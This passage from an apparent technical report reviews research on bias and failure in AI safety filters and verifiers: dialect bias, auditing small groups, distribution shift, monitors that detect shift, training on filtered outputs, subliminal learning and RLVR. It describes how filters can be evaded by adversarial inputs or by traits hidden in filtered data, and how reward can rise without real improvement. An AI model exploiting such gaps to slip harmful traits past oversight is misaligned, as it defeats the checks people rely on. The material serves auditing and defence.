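One of the harmless prompts described a photograph of an unmade bed with a laptop on it. NSFW-T's toxicity score was 0.07 for the standard version and 0.69 for the African American English one.

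OpenAI's service also did worse on regional varieties of other languages. It caught 24.1% of harmful prompts in Bavarian, compared with 31.9% in standard German, and 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic, compared with 27.7% in standard Arabic. These gaps are smaller than the service's miss rate on this test, which was about 70% even in standard English.

Unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain the results. The researchers added random typos to the standard prompts until they differed from the originals about as much as the dialect versions did, as measured by a similarity score. The typos changed NSFW-T's false alarm rate by less than half a percentage point, and Indian English also made almost no difference. The filter therefore seems to associate features of particular dialects with harmful content, much as some language models show covert prejudice against speakers of African American English.

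Including a few dialect prompts in the training data greatly improved the filter's accuracy. When the researchers retrained a filter of the same design on standard English only, its accuracy averaged 68% on the worst-served combination of dialect and prompt type. This rose to 85% when dialect prompts made up 0.5% of the training set, and to above 99% when they made up 1%. The training set had about 4,150 prompts, so 1% is only around 40 across all five dialects.

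Real speakers would probably benefit less. GPT-5.4 wrote both the training prompts and the test prompts, so the filter may have learned that model's version of each dialect. The results with 0.5% also varied widely from one training run to the next.

No native speakers checked the prompts, which is the audit's main weakness. Local reviewers can reveal errors that models miss, as they did in the earlier studies where native speakers and Arabic experts measured the errors. But those studies didn't test how much hiring such reviewers reduces bias in a company's models.

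Fact-checking in less-used languages can be weak too. *VakyArth* (2026) tested four models on whether one statement follows from another in Indian languages, using many figurative or indirect remarks. The models accepted the second statement 78.8% of the time when it followed from the first, but also 53.8% of the time when it contradicted the first, usually because they took the remark literally. If half the statements were valid, a filter with those rates would raise the valid share only to 59%. Some of the difficulty surely comes from the figurative language, which might also mislead the same models in English.

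### Auditing a small group

Batch audits also get harder when a group is rare. Detecting that women appear in 45% of outputs instead of 50% takes about 780 relevant outputs. If a fraction s of a service's traffic involves a group, an auditor who relies on ordinary use needs about 780/s interactions to detect a skew of that size in how the model portrays the group.

| Group's share of traffic | Interactions needed |
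|---|---|
| 10% | 7,800 |
| 1% | 78,000 |
| 0.1% | 780,000 |

These figures assume that the auditor can find the relevant outputs perfectly. Suppose a classifier finds 99% of the outputs about a group that makes up 1% of traffic, but also wrongly selects 1% of the rest. Half of the selected outputs will be about other people. If women's share of these other outputs is the expected 50%, their share of the whole selection will be 47.5%, and the visible skew will shrink from five points to 2.5. Detecting a skew of that size takes about 3,100 selected outputs, or nearly 160,000 interactions.

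A skew is much harder to detect if the auditor doesn't separate the group from the rest of the traffic. A 20-point skew in 1% of the traffic moves the overall average by only 0.2 points, and an auditor would need about 490,000 outputs to detect that. Detecting the same skew from outputs about the group takes only 47 of them, which would require about 4,700 interactions to collect. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) similarly warn in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that common evaluation methods obscure how models behave on rare subjects. The 2% exemption in New York's hiring rule makes problems in small groups even easier to overlook.

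An auditor can avoid most of this extra work by writing prompts about the group instead of waiting for users to do so. That brings the number back to 780 if the prompts resemble what people really ask. Reviewers who know the group would also need to check that resemblance.

The auditor still needs a reference distribution, but for small groups the real shares are often uncertain too. A national survey of 1,000 people will include only about ten members of a group that makes up 1% of the population. If half of those ten have some attribute, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

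## Unfamiliar domains and adversarial inputs

A filter's developers choose its threshold by testing it on a collection of text. If a company then uses the filter on a different kind of text, such as legal advice instead of social media posts, nobody knows its false acceptance rate until someone measures it again. Researchers call this kind of change in a system's inputs *distribution shift*.

Suppose a verifier scores outputs for how bad they look, and the scores of bad outputs follow a bell curve. The developers set the threshold so that only 5% of bad outputs score below it and pass. In a new field, bad outputs contain unfamiliar words, and their scores drop by 1.1 standard deviations. The threshold stays the same, so about 30% of bad outputs now pass.

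The table shows the effect on 10,000 outputs from a generator that hasn't changed. In both columns, 20% of its outputs are bad and the verifier accepts 95% of the good ones. (All of these figures are invented.)

| | Familiar text | Unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | 5% | 30% |
| Good outputs accepted | 7,600 | 7,600 |
| Bad outputs accepted | 100 | 600 |
| Outputs rejected | 2,300 | 1,800 |
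| Bad share of accepted outputs | 1.3% | 7.3% |

Users now receive six times as many bad outputs, but the developer sees only that the filter is rejecting less, which could look like an improvement. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, point out that the number of blocked items can't reveal harm that gets past a filter. When they tested Llama Guard 3 on ten categories of harm, the rate at which harm got past it ranged from 10.5% to 40.9%.

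A rule that corrects a skew by rejecting some stories at random also becomes unreliable when the domain shifts. For the surgeon stories, the software kept one in nine stories about men because the generator wrote about women 10% of the time. If a developer used the same rule for stories about vets, and the generator made 30% of vets women, 79% of the accepted stories would be about women.

### Specialist subjects

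In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk. Someone who asks how to hide large haircuts wants help misstating what assets are worth, but a filter trained on everyday conversation may not flag the request as harmful.

*ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on 2,275 examples of this kind from finance, medicine and law. The table compares the filters' F1 scores (out of 100) on these prompts with their average on six public tests.

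| Filter | Public tests | Specialist subjects |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 36.7 | 0.5 |
| ShieldGemma | 68.4 | 17.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78.9 | 71.1 |
| WildGuard | 84.2 | 84.4 |
| Aegis-Guard (defensive version) | 75.5 | 82.9 |

ShieldGemma and Aegis-Guard were seven points apart on the public tests, but 66 points apart on the specialist ones. On finance, ShieldGemma scored 2.4, which means it missed nearly every harmful prompt. Llama Guard 3 did worse on specialist prompts than on public ones, but its score for checking models' answers rose from 66.8 to 84.2.

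Some of these differences reflect disagreement about what counts as harm. For example, one prompt labeled harmful was about arbitrage betting, which isn't always illegal. Three language models assigned the labels, and experts checked only the finance ones. OpenAI's service mainly looks for content such as hate and violence, so its score of 0.5 mostly reflects that this task is outside its scope.

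Choi and colleagues also trained their own filter, which scored 93.3 on the specialist prompts. It scored 85.3 when trained without the specialist examples. The test favors this filter because the same process produced both the test and the filter's training examples.

*Poly-Guard* (2025) found similar unevenness among 19 guard models in eight domains. But models performed fairly consistently across topics within a domain, so a developer may be able to test each domain without testing every topic in it.

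### The same subject from another source

A filter can also fail on a familiar subject if the text comes from a different source than its training data. Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, trained BERT on one collection of English hate speech and tested it on another, using all six train-test pairings of three collections. They measured AUC, the chance that a model scores a random hateful post higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

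The last column of the table estimates how many harmless posts each model would flag if its threshold let through only 5% of hateful ones. It assumes that the scores of hateful and harmless posts follow bell curves of equal width.

| | Average AUC | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on another collection | 0.672 | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B, with instructions only | 0.874 | 51% |
| BERT, retrained with Llama's labels and 2,000 human ones | 0.914 | 39% |

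If a verifier still ranks outputs well in a new domain, moving the threshold can restore a low false acceptance rate. BERT no longer ranked them well, so a threshold that caught the missed hate speech would also wrongly flag a large amount of other text.

The retrained BERT needed between 200 and 800 human labels, depending on the pairing, to beat the best method that used none. The researchers picked the best version for each pairing by its test score, which slightly inflates the result. Retraining BERT on its own most confident predictions lowered its AUC to 0.647.

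The three collections also define hate differently. For example, one covers only hate against women and immigrants, so some of BERT's "errors" would have been correct under the definition it learned.

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, tried to separate the effect of a new source from the effect of a new language. They trained a model on one English collection and tested it on a second collection in English, French and Arabic. They attributed the drop in performance in English to the new source and any further drop in French or Arabic to the language, and found that the source had a much larger effect.

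But the comparison probably understates the effect of language. Only 11.8% of the English posts in the second collection were inoffensive, compared with 20.4% of the French and 27.3% of the Arabic ones. The measure gives both classes equal weight and tends to be lower when one class is rare. Class imbalance therefore adds more to the English loss than to the other two, and subtracting the full English loss from them attributes too little to language.

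They also found that training the model further on a few examples from the new source improved its results there but made it worse at its original task. Performance on the original task fell four to nine times as much as when they trained on old and new data together. A developer who adapts a filter to a new source should therefore rerun the old tests too.

### New generators and new questions

Judges can go out of date when the generator changes. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to a difficult maths problem. They trained the judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Each pair of answers was shown in both orders, and a judge scored a point only if it picked the correct answer both times, so guessing would give 25%.

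Every judge did worse on the newer models' answers. The best one, built on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, fell from 71.4% to 65.2%. Some of that drop occurred because the newer answers are harder to judge, since the same Mistral model without judge training also fell, from 40.8% to 38.0%. Training the judge on newer answers instead of older ones raised its score to 71.1%. A smaller judge gained the most from newer training data, improving by 7.6 points.

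Nearly all the judges also did worse on new questions. The Mistral judge trained on newer answers scored 81.3% on questions from its training data paired with different answers, and 71.1% on new questions. A developer who tests a judge on questions from its training data will therefore overestimate how well it does on new ones, even if all the answers are new.

*Divergent Paths* (2026) reports a sharper contrast for a model that predicts whether an AI agent's attempt at a task will succeed. Its predictions carried over fairly well to agents it hadn't seen, especially when its training data came from more than one agent, but on unfamiliar sets of tasks it did no better than an untrained version. Adding more kinds of tasks to its training data didn't fix this.

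### Newer models cope better with entailment

In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025), Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues tested whether models could judge entailment on unfamiliar text. They compared language models with *encoders*, an older type of model that includes BERT. Encoders classify text but don't write it. All the training examples came from SNLI, a large collection of simple sentence pairs.

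| Accuracy | SNLI | Harder unfamiliar tests | Easier unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-large, an encoder | 93.1% | 48.4% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, trained on SNLI | 92.6% | 65.9% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, not trained on SNLI | 82.4% | 76.9% | 79.2% |

The first two models scored almost the same on SNLI itself. On the harder tests they were 17.5 points apart, although Gemini was trained on only 10,000 SNLI examples and DeBERTa on the full set of more than half a million.

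Three of the six harder tests come from a project in which people wrote examples to fool encoders, so those tests exaggerate Gemini 2.0 Flash's lead over encoders. On WANLI, another of the six, the lead was only about one point. But the lead doesn't depend entirely on those three tests, and current models are probably stronger than Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Training on SNLI raised Gemini's score on that dataset by 10 points but lowered its score on the harder tests by 11. GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern, with a loss of 5 points on the harder tests. A company that expects to check many kinds of documents may be better off with the original model than with one trained on a single kind.

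### Average and worst cases

So far, the inputs were unfamiliar by accident. An adversary deliberately chooses inputs on which the system is likely to fail.

For an input x, let b(x) be the chance that the generator writes a bad output and f(x) the chance that the verifier accepts it. The chance that a bad output reaches the user is

e(x) = b(x) × f(x)

If P(x) is how often users send each input, the average and worst-case error rates are

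average = Σ P(x)e(x)

worst case = the largest e(x) for any x

A normal test estimates the average failure rate. Suppose the generator writes something bad for a typical input 10% of the time, and the verifier accepts 5% of those bad outputs, so a bad output gets through 0.5% of the time. For one unusual input, the two rates might be 90% and 80%, so a bad output gets through 72% of the time. If only one in 10,000 users sends that input, it hardly affects the average, and a test of 1,000 inputs sampled from normal use has a 90% chance of missing it. Someone who discovers the input can send it repeatedly and get a bad output through on 72% of attempts.

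Average accuracy can hide large differences even when no one is trying to fool the model. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), models' accuracy at detecting toxic text ranged from 41% to 100% depending on which group the text targeted. The models were also about 20% more accurate on text written by GPT-3 than on text written by people, so a test made of machine-written examples could make a filter look better than it is.

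*reWordBench* (2025) tested reward models on altered versions of the same examples. The models' accuracy often fell sharply, in many cases to below chance. Changes designed to be difficult usually caused larger drops, but natural changes caused large ones too. Of the seven reward models of one type, the most accurate on the original examples was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 kinds of change. Training a reward model to handle paraphrases also made it more robust to other changes, so this weakness is at least partly fixable.

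The generator can also be the weak point. In the 2021 DeepMind experiment, toxic prompts led to far more toxic text even with the filter on. Theoretical work suggests that, under certain assumptions, if a model still has any chance of producing a behavior, some input can make that behavior likely again. A sound proof checker, by contrast, never accepts an invalid proof, whatever the input.

Adversaries are probably less of a concern for skewed associations than for hateful text or false claims. One hateful answer can do harm, but a person who manipulates the model into writing sexist stories about surgeons changes only a tiny share of all the stories it writes. They would have to publish a great many of these stories to affect the overall pattern.

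### False statements in questions

*AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders et al., 2026) measured whether models correct a false statement that a user confidently presents as part of a question. Its 400 questions cover health, finance and law at basic and advanced levels. An answer counted as correct if a reader would realize from it that the statement was false.

| Model | Average | Best category | Worst category |
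|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 96% | 82% |
| Qwen3-30B | 78.2% | 94% | 55% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 73.3% | 80% | 65% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.5% | 92% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 71.0% | 96% | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.3% | 92% | 48% |

GPT-OSS-20B matched GPT-5 on basic finance, at 96%, but scored only 54% on advanced finance. A bank that tested it on only basic questions would have missed this weakness. In law, the models on average did better on advanced questions than on basic ones. Szelestey and colleagues suggest that common legal myths in the training data could explain this.

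The differences were even greater between individual questions. All six models corrected the claim that drinking milk protects against prostate cancer, but none corrected the claim that glucosamine, a joint supplement, has no effect on lifespan.

Not every failure in this test would mislead someone. One finance question began with a false statement about a measure of solvency and then asked about a different measure. All six models were counted as failing, but a model could answer that question well without mentioning the statement. GPT-5 also helped write the facts and their false versions, which may have given it an advantage.

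Qwen3-Next-80B gave no usable answer to 94 of the 400 questions. When the researchers removed all 175 questions for which at least one model gave no usable answer, Qwen's average rose to 94.7%, ahead of GPT-5 at 91.4%. The first table is more relevant to someone choosing a model, because users will also ask questions like the ones removed. All six models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

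Qwen3-30B's answers contained almost the same number of correct facts with and without the false statements in the question, averaging 7.70 and 7.65 respectively. This is reassuring about the rest of the answer. But if a model ignores a false statement and writes eight true sentences, a verifier that checks only those sentences will accept the answer, and the user will go on believing the false statement. The verifier needs to check the question as well.

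### Re-testing, abstention and human referral

Re-testing can detect a large rise in false acceptances with few examples. Suppose a developer collects 20 bad outputs from a new domain and checks whether the verifier accepts at least four. This would happen less than 2% of the time if the false acceptance rate were 5%, but about 89% of the time if it were 30%.

Finding the 20 bad outputs can take more work. If 20% of outputs are bad, people need to read about 100 unfiltered outputs. If 1% are bad, they need to read about 2,000.

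Software can help decide when to re-test a safety filter. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a monitor that compares a filter's recent scores with earlier ones. The monitor detected 86.8% of the shifts in a simulation. False alarms became 5.4 times as common on varied traffic like a real service's, unless the monitor was first recalibrated on similar traffic.

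Sandoval and Topcu's monitor reads the filter's internal activations and estimates how likely each verdict is to be wrong. To test it, they gradually added one new category of harm at a time to recorded traffic. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new material made up 11.5% of the traffic. It also raised 14 false alarms in 90 runs where nothing had changed.

In a separate set of 100 runs, the researchers responded to each alarm by labeling new examples and updating the monitor, which can also overturn the filter's verdicts. In 79 runs, this kept the system within five points of its earlier standard, typically with 600 labels. The updated version caught more harm than the old one in only 44 of those 79 runs, so calling all of them repairs would overstate the result. When the researchers introduced several new categories in sequence, the last category set off no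 alarm in two of the five sequences.

*Abstention* means that the verifier gives no verdict when its confidence is low. The system can then withhold the output or refer it to a person. In the example at the start of this section, the verifier accepted 8,200 outputs in the unfamiliar domain, and 600 of them were bad. Suppose it instead refers the 820 with the lowest confidence to reviewers who make no mistakes. If half of the bad outputs are among them, the bad share of what users receive falls from 7.3% to 3.8%. If the verifier's confidence is just as high for its mistakes as for its correct verdicts, only about 60 of the bad outputs will be among them, and the share falls to 6.6%.

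Sandoval and Topcu found that filters were often confident about the harmful items they missed, so their scores were a poor guide to which verdicts needed another look. Using the filters' internal activations to choose which verdicts to recheck caught between 9 and 49 percentage points more of the missed harm. Companies that rent a filter over the internet usually don't have access to those activations.

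Automatically overturning the doubtful verdicts avoids the cost of reviewers but introduces new mistakes. In the most successful case, Sandoval and Topcu's system caught 81% of the harmful items that a filter called Beaver had passed, but it also raised the share of safe items blocked from 1.8% to 8.8%.

Reviewers' decisions can also serve as labels for the next re-test, as long as they read some outputs chosen at random. If reviewers see only outputs that the verifier scored with low confidence, they won't find its high-confidence mistakes. To check for skew, the developer also has to repeat the batch audit with prompts from the new domain.

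## Training on outputs that passed a filter

Filtering outputs does not change the generator, but many developers now use filtered outputs as training data. The generator produces many texts, a verifier rejects some, and the developer trains a model on the rest. The new model can then generate the data for another round.

Training on cross-entropy loss pulls a model towards the proportions in its training text, which here are the proportions left by the filter. If training worked perfectly and the verifier stayed the same, the probability of an output after k rounds would be

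pₖ(y) = p₀(y) × v(y)ᵏ / Z

where p₀ is the first generator's probability, v is the chance that the verifier accepts the output, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two outputs with the same v keep the same odds in every round, so a skew among acceptable outputs becomes the next model's starting point. If v differs even slightly between them, the difference compounds.

### Two rounds of surgeon stories

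Suppose that 10% of a model's surgeon stories are about women and that all of the stories are harmless. The verifier wrongly rejects 10% of the stories about men and 20% of those about women. (These figures are invented.)

| | Men | Women | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model writes | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10.0% |
| Filter accepts | 8,100 | 800 | 9.0% |
| Second model writes | 9,101 | 899 | 9.0% |
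| Filter accepts | 8,191 | 719 | 8.1% |

In a third model, women's share would start at 8.1%, and after ten rounds it would be 3.3%. Switching the filter off wouldn't restore the missing stories, because the model itself is now skewed.

Mixing in older data limits the decline. If half of each round's training set came from the first model's unfiltered stories, women's share would settle at about 9.1%, but the mixing would not correct the original 10%.

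Small groups can also vanish by chance. A group that appears in one story in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a training set of 1,000 stories. *Model collapse* is the damage, including the loss of rare cases, that builds up when models train repeatedly on their own outputs.

### Retraining without a verifier

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, ran the loop with no verifier. They trained a small Qwen model on 27,752 human-written biographies, divided evenly among 28 professions. In each round, the model completed each biography from its first 30 tokens, and the researchers trained it on those completions. Their score for the gender gap in how well the model recognized people's professions rose from 13.2 to 19.4 in five rounds.

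Perplexity fell from 16.1 to 10.6 over the same rounds, but it was measured on each round's own training text, so the fall may only mean that the text had become easier to predict.

Their claim that bias worsens before general ability does has mixed support. When they restarted from the original model each time, one round raised the gap to 17.5 and left the score on a general knowledge test at 42%. When they kept training the same model, the knowledge score fell by ten points over the five rounds. In a third version, the model wrote whole biographies after reading three examples. The gap peaked at 18.8 and then fell almost to its starting point, by which time the model did no better than guessing on the knowledge test.

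In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) had a small Gemma model write new instructions based on earlier ones for three generations, without retraining it. One measure of gender bias rose from 0.080 to 0.109 when the first instructions had little bias, and fell from 0.273 to 0.203 when they had a lot. The researchers conclude that the text drifts towards the model's own level of bias. That's plausible, but the two scores were still far apart at the end, and a second measure rose from 0.200 to 0.342 in the run that started with little bias.

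They also tried filtering out the most stereotyped instructions. A classifier trained on the results became less biased in one run (0.424 to 0.241), more biased in another (0.140 to 0.278) and no different in the third. Adding a gender-swapped version of each instruction worked better, reducing the average bias from 0.207 to 0.018.

### Subliminal learning

A filter can also miss a trait because the text never refers to it. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*. They told a *teacher* model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that referred to the preference and trained a *student*, a copy of the same original model, on the rest. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that students trained this way chose owls as their favorite animal 48 percentage points more often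 than before training. Harmful tendencies also passed from teacher to student through filtered numbers.

In Gisler, He and Qiu's March 2026 study, GPT-4.1 nano was both teacher and student. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 ordinary sentences unrelated to animals, and the teacher, told to love a particular animal, paraphrased each one about 15 times.

The filtering was strict. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or lower. They also removed paraphrases containing words related to the animal. When a third model rechecked the accepted paraphrases, it rejected only about 2% of them.

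The researchers trained each student on 10,000 pairs of prompts and paraphrases, then asked it 50 questions about its favorite animal, 200 times each. For comparison, they trained other students on paraphrases from a teacher with no stated preference.

| Teacher's favorite animal | Rise in student's preference, unrelated sentences | Rise, sentences attacking the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 points | 18.1 points |
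| Eagle | 11.1 points | 12.8 points |
| Owl | 3.6 points (could be chance) | not tested |
| Elephant | 2.6 points | not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 points | not tested |

In the last column, the teacher paraphrased sentences such as one calling dolphins vicious bullies. The student still came to prefer dolphins, by almost as much as before. The frequent mentions of dolphins don't explain this, because the neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same sentences had no clear effect.

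This is a distributional bias because the preference seems to lie in which of many faithful wordings the teacher tends to choose, and testing for faithfulness doesn't change that tendency.

But preferences transferred strongly for only two of the five animals, and all five were already among GPT-4.1 nano's favorites. Teacher and student were the same model. No human checked the paraphrases, so subtle differences in meaning could have remained. Paraphrasing also puts little pressure on a student's opinions, and contradictory text might block a preference more effectively if the task were to argue for a view.

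### How a preference gets into numbers

The leading explanation involves a *steering vector*, a list of values that researchers add to a model's internal activations to push its behavior in some direction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) found that telling a teacher to love cats has much the same effect as adding such a vector. The vector slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student can imitate those numbers by learning a similar vector, which also changes its answers about animals.

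They tested this by removing the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote, which eliminated nearly all of the transfer. Adding the vector without any instruction about cats produced transfer. For four animals, including raccoons and giraffes, the vector didn't change the model's stated preference, and none of those preferences transferred.

There is some dispute about how fragile the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed the effect to *LoRA*, a training method that saves computing resources by restricting how a model can change. In their tests, transfer disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters. It also weakened or disappeared when the instructions at the start of the prompt differed between training and testing.

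Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) have since corrected the first part in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. With 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats, the most restricted form of LoRA produced a student that named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for unrestricted training. The 87% is a best case, because they reported each setup at the training speed that gave the most transfer. With 500,000 sequences, unrestricted training also transferred the preference strongly, so a dataset that seems safe in a small trial may not be safe at full scale.

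Traits more complex than a favorite animal can also transfer. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a teacher learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, and then wrote number sequences. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's. So training on data that mentions neither men nor women can make a model treat them differently. This student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token, which contain more information than the written numbers alone.

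### Transfer between different models

Using a different model as the student weakens the effect considerably. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured this in small open models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They counted the training runs that gave the animal a higher probability than any control run did, and recorded how much the probability rose in those runs.

| Student compared with teacher | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
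|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different design | 14% | 2.5 points |

The last column leaves out the runs that didn't beat the controls, so it overstates the typical effect. But small effects could still matter if developers repeat the loop.

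Ordinary text may carry traits between models more easily than numbers do. Feng and colleagues describe research in which a preference passed from one model to another through filtered answers to everyday questions. Follow-up work found faint traces of the preference in the answers, which people and language models could often identify by reading. A better filter might therefore prevent some of this transfer.

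Tests on the whole dataset look more promising. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same overall frequencies. In one family of models, the random numbers kept 40% to 92% of the transfer, which means that much of the signal was in how often each number appeared, and a simple count can detect that. In another family, they kept only 5% to 36%.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for the instruction that would make an entire dataset of numbers most probable. In 18 of 20 attempts, the instruction they recovered named the teacher's preferred animal. The search could reveal this preference even when a student trained on the data didn't acquire it. In this test, they had access to the model that wrote the numbers, but an outside auditor might not.

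### Verified synthetic data

Filtering does make training on synthetic data work better, at least for a while. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied the loop with an imperfect verifier. They proved, for a simple statistical model, that repeated rounds move the estimate towards whatever the verifier treats as correct. With enough data in each round,

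distance from the verifier's view after k rounds ≤ ρᵏ × starting distance

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1.

In an invented example, the true value is 10, the verifier's filter is centered on 12, and the model starts at 5. If each round halves the distance to 12, the model moves to 8.5, then 10.25, then 11.1, and continues toward 12. Its error falls from 5 to 0.25 in two rounds and then rises toward 2. A developer who checked only the first two rounds would expect further gains. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model approaches 12, but the model still ends up there.

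Yi and colleagues saw the early gains in experiments with images of handwritten digits. They trained a generator on 500 real images and then on its own filtered output for 40 rounds. The best version scored 21.2 on a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, close to the 17.6 of a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Without filtering, the images deteriorated badly. Weaker verifiers brought smaller gains, and some made the generator worse.

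In this experiment, the researchers kept the top 10% of images for each digit separately, because keeping the best-scoring images overall would have left too many digits that are easy to draw and too few of the others. Even then, the filter tended to reject less common ways of drawing a digit. A developer could set similar quotas for men and women in stories about surgeons.

Filtering by score can narrow the outputs more than filtering by a yes-or-no verdict. Yi and colleagues cite a proof that repeatedly keeping the outputs people prefer eventually leaves only those with the highest reward. If raters or reward models score typical stories slightly higher, each round of filtering applies that preference again.

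### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Developers also use verifiers to train models directly, without first building a dataset. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model writes several answers to a problem, and a verifier such as an answer key or a test suite gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. A common version then calculates

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

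and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all eight are right, even if seven use one method and the eighth uses another. When only some are right, a method that produces three right answers gets three times as much total reinforcement as one that produces a single right answer, so the common method can increase its lead.

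The reward can also differ from what the developer wants. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model learning to write programs with proofs that they work. The verifier gave partial credit to programs that it could build but not prove correct, so the quick rise in average reward didn't establish that the model had become better at writing provably correct programs.

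### Wider or only sharper?

Researchers disagree about whether this training lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable at those it could already solve. They often measure the difference with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In an invented example, a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. Training changes these rates to 80% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 40%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50% because the model no longer solves the second problem.

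*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reported that, on maths tests, trained models did better than the original models when given a few attempts at each problem, but worse when given tens or hundreds. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found the same reversal with 64 attempts, though on only 30 problems.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the models they were trained from. Under tight length limits, much of the improvement came from finishing before the limit. With longer limits, the trained models were mainly more reliable. Problems that the original model had failed eight times out of eight added at most 2.1 points to the score, after subtracting the reverse cases. Yang rechecked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and 3.5% of those apparent gains held up.

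On the other side, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that pass@k gives models credit for lucky answers, because an original model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right number through bad reasoning. When the researchers also required correct reasoning, training improved the results at every number of attempts. This weakens the evidence from final answers alone, but it doesn't explain why so few of the new solutions in Yang's study held up.

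Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, widened the range of problems that models could solve. They found problems that a model could barely solve or couldn't solve in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then used reinforcement learning. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Since the new methods came from the teacher, this is evidence that reinforcement learning can build on outside help, but not that a verifier's verdicts are enough to widen the range.

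*The Invisible Leash* (2025) concludes that the usual methods mostly preserve the range of solutions a model already has. It also notes the argument that this happens mainly in subjects the original model already knew well, and that training can add much more in other subjects. Yang cites a report that much longer training also expands the range. The strongest evidence for sharpening comes from fairly small open models, so it is weak evidence about the largest models and training runs.

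Such training could narrow the mix of characters in stories too, but nobody appears to have run the experiment proposed earlier to test this.

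## Removing the bias from the model

Debiasing deliberately changes a model's skew, which training on filtered outputs can also change by accident. Developers can mean quite different things by "removing a bias".

The easiest standard to check is equal behavior on a test. For example, a model passes a paired test if it gives emergency calls the same priority with and without a Muslim name. Equal behavior in every context is a much higher standard, and testing can't confirm it because nobody can test every context. The strictest standard is that the model's internal activations contain no usable information about which group a person belongs to. If nothing inside a hiring model distinguished male applicants from female ones, it couldn't treat them differently, whatever else the prompt contained.

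That standard suits hiring better than storytelling. A model that writes about a surgeon has to keep track of the surgeon's gender, or the pronouns will change from one sentence to the next. And if the prompt doesn't specify the surgeon's gender, there is no gender to erase from it. The skew comes from the link between the job and the gender, which a developer can weaken by changing the training data.

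### Rebalancing the training data

In the earlier example, "she" follows "The nurse said that" 80 times and "he" 20 times, so the model learns a probability of 80% for "she". *Counterfactual data augmentation* adds a copy of each sentence with the gendered words swapped. The text then contains each pronoun 100 times, so the loss is lowest when the model gives each a probability of 50%.

Instead of adding copies, a developer can swap the words in a randomly chosen fraction s of the sentences. The share of "she" becomes

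0.8(1 − s) + 0.2s = 0.8 − 0.6s

Swapping half of the sentences gives 50%, and swapping a sixth gives 70%, so the method can also produce unequal shares.

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers often continue training an existing model on a smaller set of swapped text. But mechanical swaps produce sentences that people rarely write, such as one about a pregnant man, and training on them can make the model worse at ordinary language.

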